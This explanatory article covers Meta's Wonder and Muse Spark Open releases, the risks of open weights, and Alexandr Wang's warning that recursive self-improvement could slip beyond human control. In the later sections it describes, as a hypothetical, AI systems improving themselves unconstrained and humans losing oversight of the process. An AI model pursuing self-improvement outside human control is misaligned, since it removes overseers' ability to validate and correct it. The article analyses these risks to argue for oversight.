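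In April, Meta rated Muse Spark's cyber risk "moderate or lower" largely because the model wasn't very good at hacking. That argument is harder to make for Wonder, which came first on Vals's cybersecurity tests, so Meta needs to base its safety case on safeguards against misuse instead.

### Opening the older generation

Three days after Wonder, Meta released the weights of Muse Spark Open. The announcement does not give the version of Muse Spark it is based on, but its cover image's file name refers to Spark 1.2. If Meta opened that version, the company already had two better models, Spark 1.3 and Wonder.

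Releasing an older generation lets Meta see how people use and misuse a model before giving up control of its weights. It also keeps the newest model for paying customers. Many developers can use Muse Spark Open for free, although its licence limits commercial use.

The model can run outside a data centre, and Meta ran it on two Apple Mac Studios with 512 gigabytes of memory each. At one byte per parameter, its 816 billion parameters take up 816 gigabytes, which fits in the machines' combined memory of about a terabyte. Once someone has the weights on their own machines, Meta can't monitor them or withdraw the model.

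Meta gave the model extra safety training for this reason and published detailed results in a document that accompanied the weights. The full evaluation report was to be "available soon". Muse Spark's report had also appeared after the launch, but Meta could have withdrawn that model if outside experts had found a serious problem in the report. Meta cannot withdraw open weights, so a late report can only help people prepare for problems in a model that is already in circulation.

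### Wang's warning

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's model Claude to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers. He released the proof on 20 November 2026, and the community behind Lean, a language in which computers check proofs, certified it as correct the next day. On 22 November Wang wrote on X that "superintelligence is arriving". *‘Superintelligence is arriving’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes him as saying that AI models are "clearly going to be intelligent enough to automate all of AI research". Wang wrote that the remaining obstacles were "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation".

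AI that can do AI research could help build a better model, which would then do the research better still, a process called recursive self-improvement. *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans* (Giella, 2026) reports that Wang found it hard to imagine humanity keeping control of this process if it were "fully unconstrained", or of a superintelligence "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field". He wanted the AI industry to depart from its "default path", and criticised its "lazy thinking" in treating superintelligence as inevitable.

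Zuckerberg had already written, in a 2025 policy paper quoted by The Decoder, that Meta had begun to see "glimpses of our AI systems improving themselves", although the improvement was slow. His later essay, *The Future is for Everyone*, is much more optimistic than Wang's post. He finds it surprising that so many people who develop AI talk about "doom". He thinks the danger lies in concentrating the technology in a few institutions, and proposes "balance of power as the foundation of safety". Wide access might stop one company or government from dominating everyone else, but it does not address Wang's worry that nobody would be in control.

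Wang's post caused a backlash from left and right. Jon Favreau, a former speechwriter for Barack Obama, called it madness and said elected leaders should stop the AI companies from handing over control. The conservative commentator Megyn Kelly asked how many more warnings people needed. Wang replied that he was saying "this path is not inevitable". As evidence that leadership mattered, he pointed to Meta's decision to delay Muse for months and to Zuckerberg's call for most computing power to go to serving customers rather than to AI that improves itself.

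Zuckerberg announced the delay in September, according to Business Times' *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse for Months* (2026). Two weeks earlier, Wang had told Axios that Meta didn't have to pause. Both statements can be true if Meta held back a product, apparently the Muse assistant it launched that month, while its researchers kept working. Such a delay protects users but doesn't slow the development of larger models.

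At the same time, Zuckerberg rejected a coordinated industry-wide slowdown. He argued that AI companies already have strong commercial and legal reasons to make their systems safe and aligned with users. Those reasons are strongest when a faulty product harms a customer, who can leave or sue, and weaker when the harm would fall mainly on other people or when a company fears that a competitor will overtake it. Forlini reports the view that a slowdown would fail if even one major developer refused to join, so Meta's refusal matters well beyond the company.

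Wang's preference for serving customers is the closest thing in his reply to a limit on self-improvement, and it is a loose one. If Meta had five gigawatts of computing power for AI and used 60% of it for customers, the remaining two gigawatts would still be about four times what Prometheus had in August. A limit set as a share of computing power also rises with every data centre Meta adds.

Automated research would make it harder to validate each generation before building the next, because people need time to examine the results. Meta took six months to get from Muse Spark to Wonder. If each new generation halved the time needed for the next, the following gaps would be three months, six weeks and three weeks. Meta took almost three weeks after releasing Muse Spark just to publish the full safety report. The obstacles Wang described might prevent this acceleration, since experiments take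 time even when an AI designs them. But if he is right about what the models will soon be able to do, Meta needs to decide in advance which results would make it stop. It does not appear to have announced any such rule since his warning.
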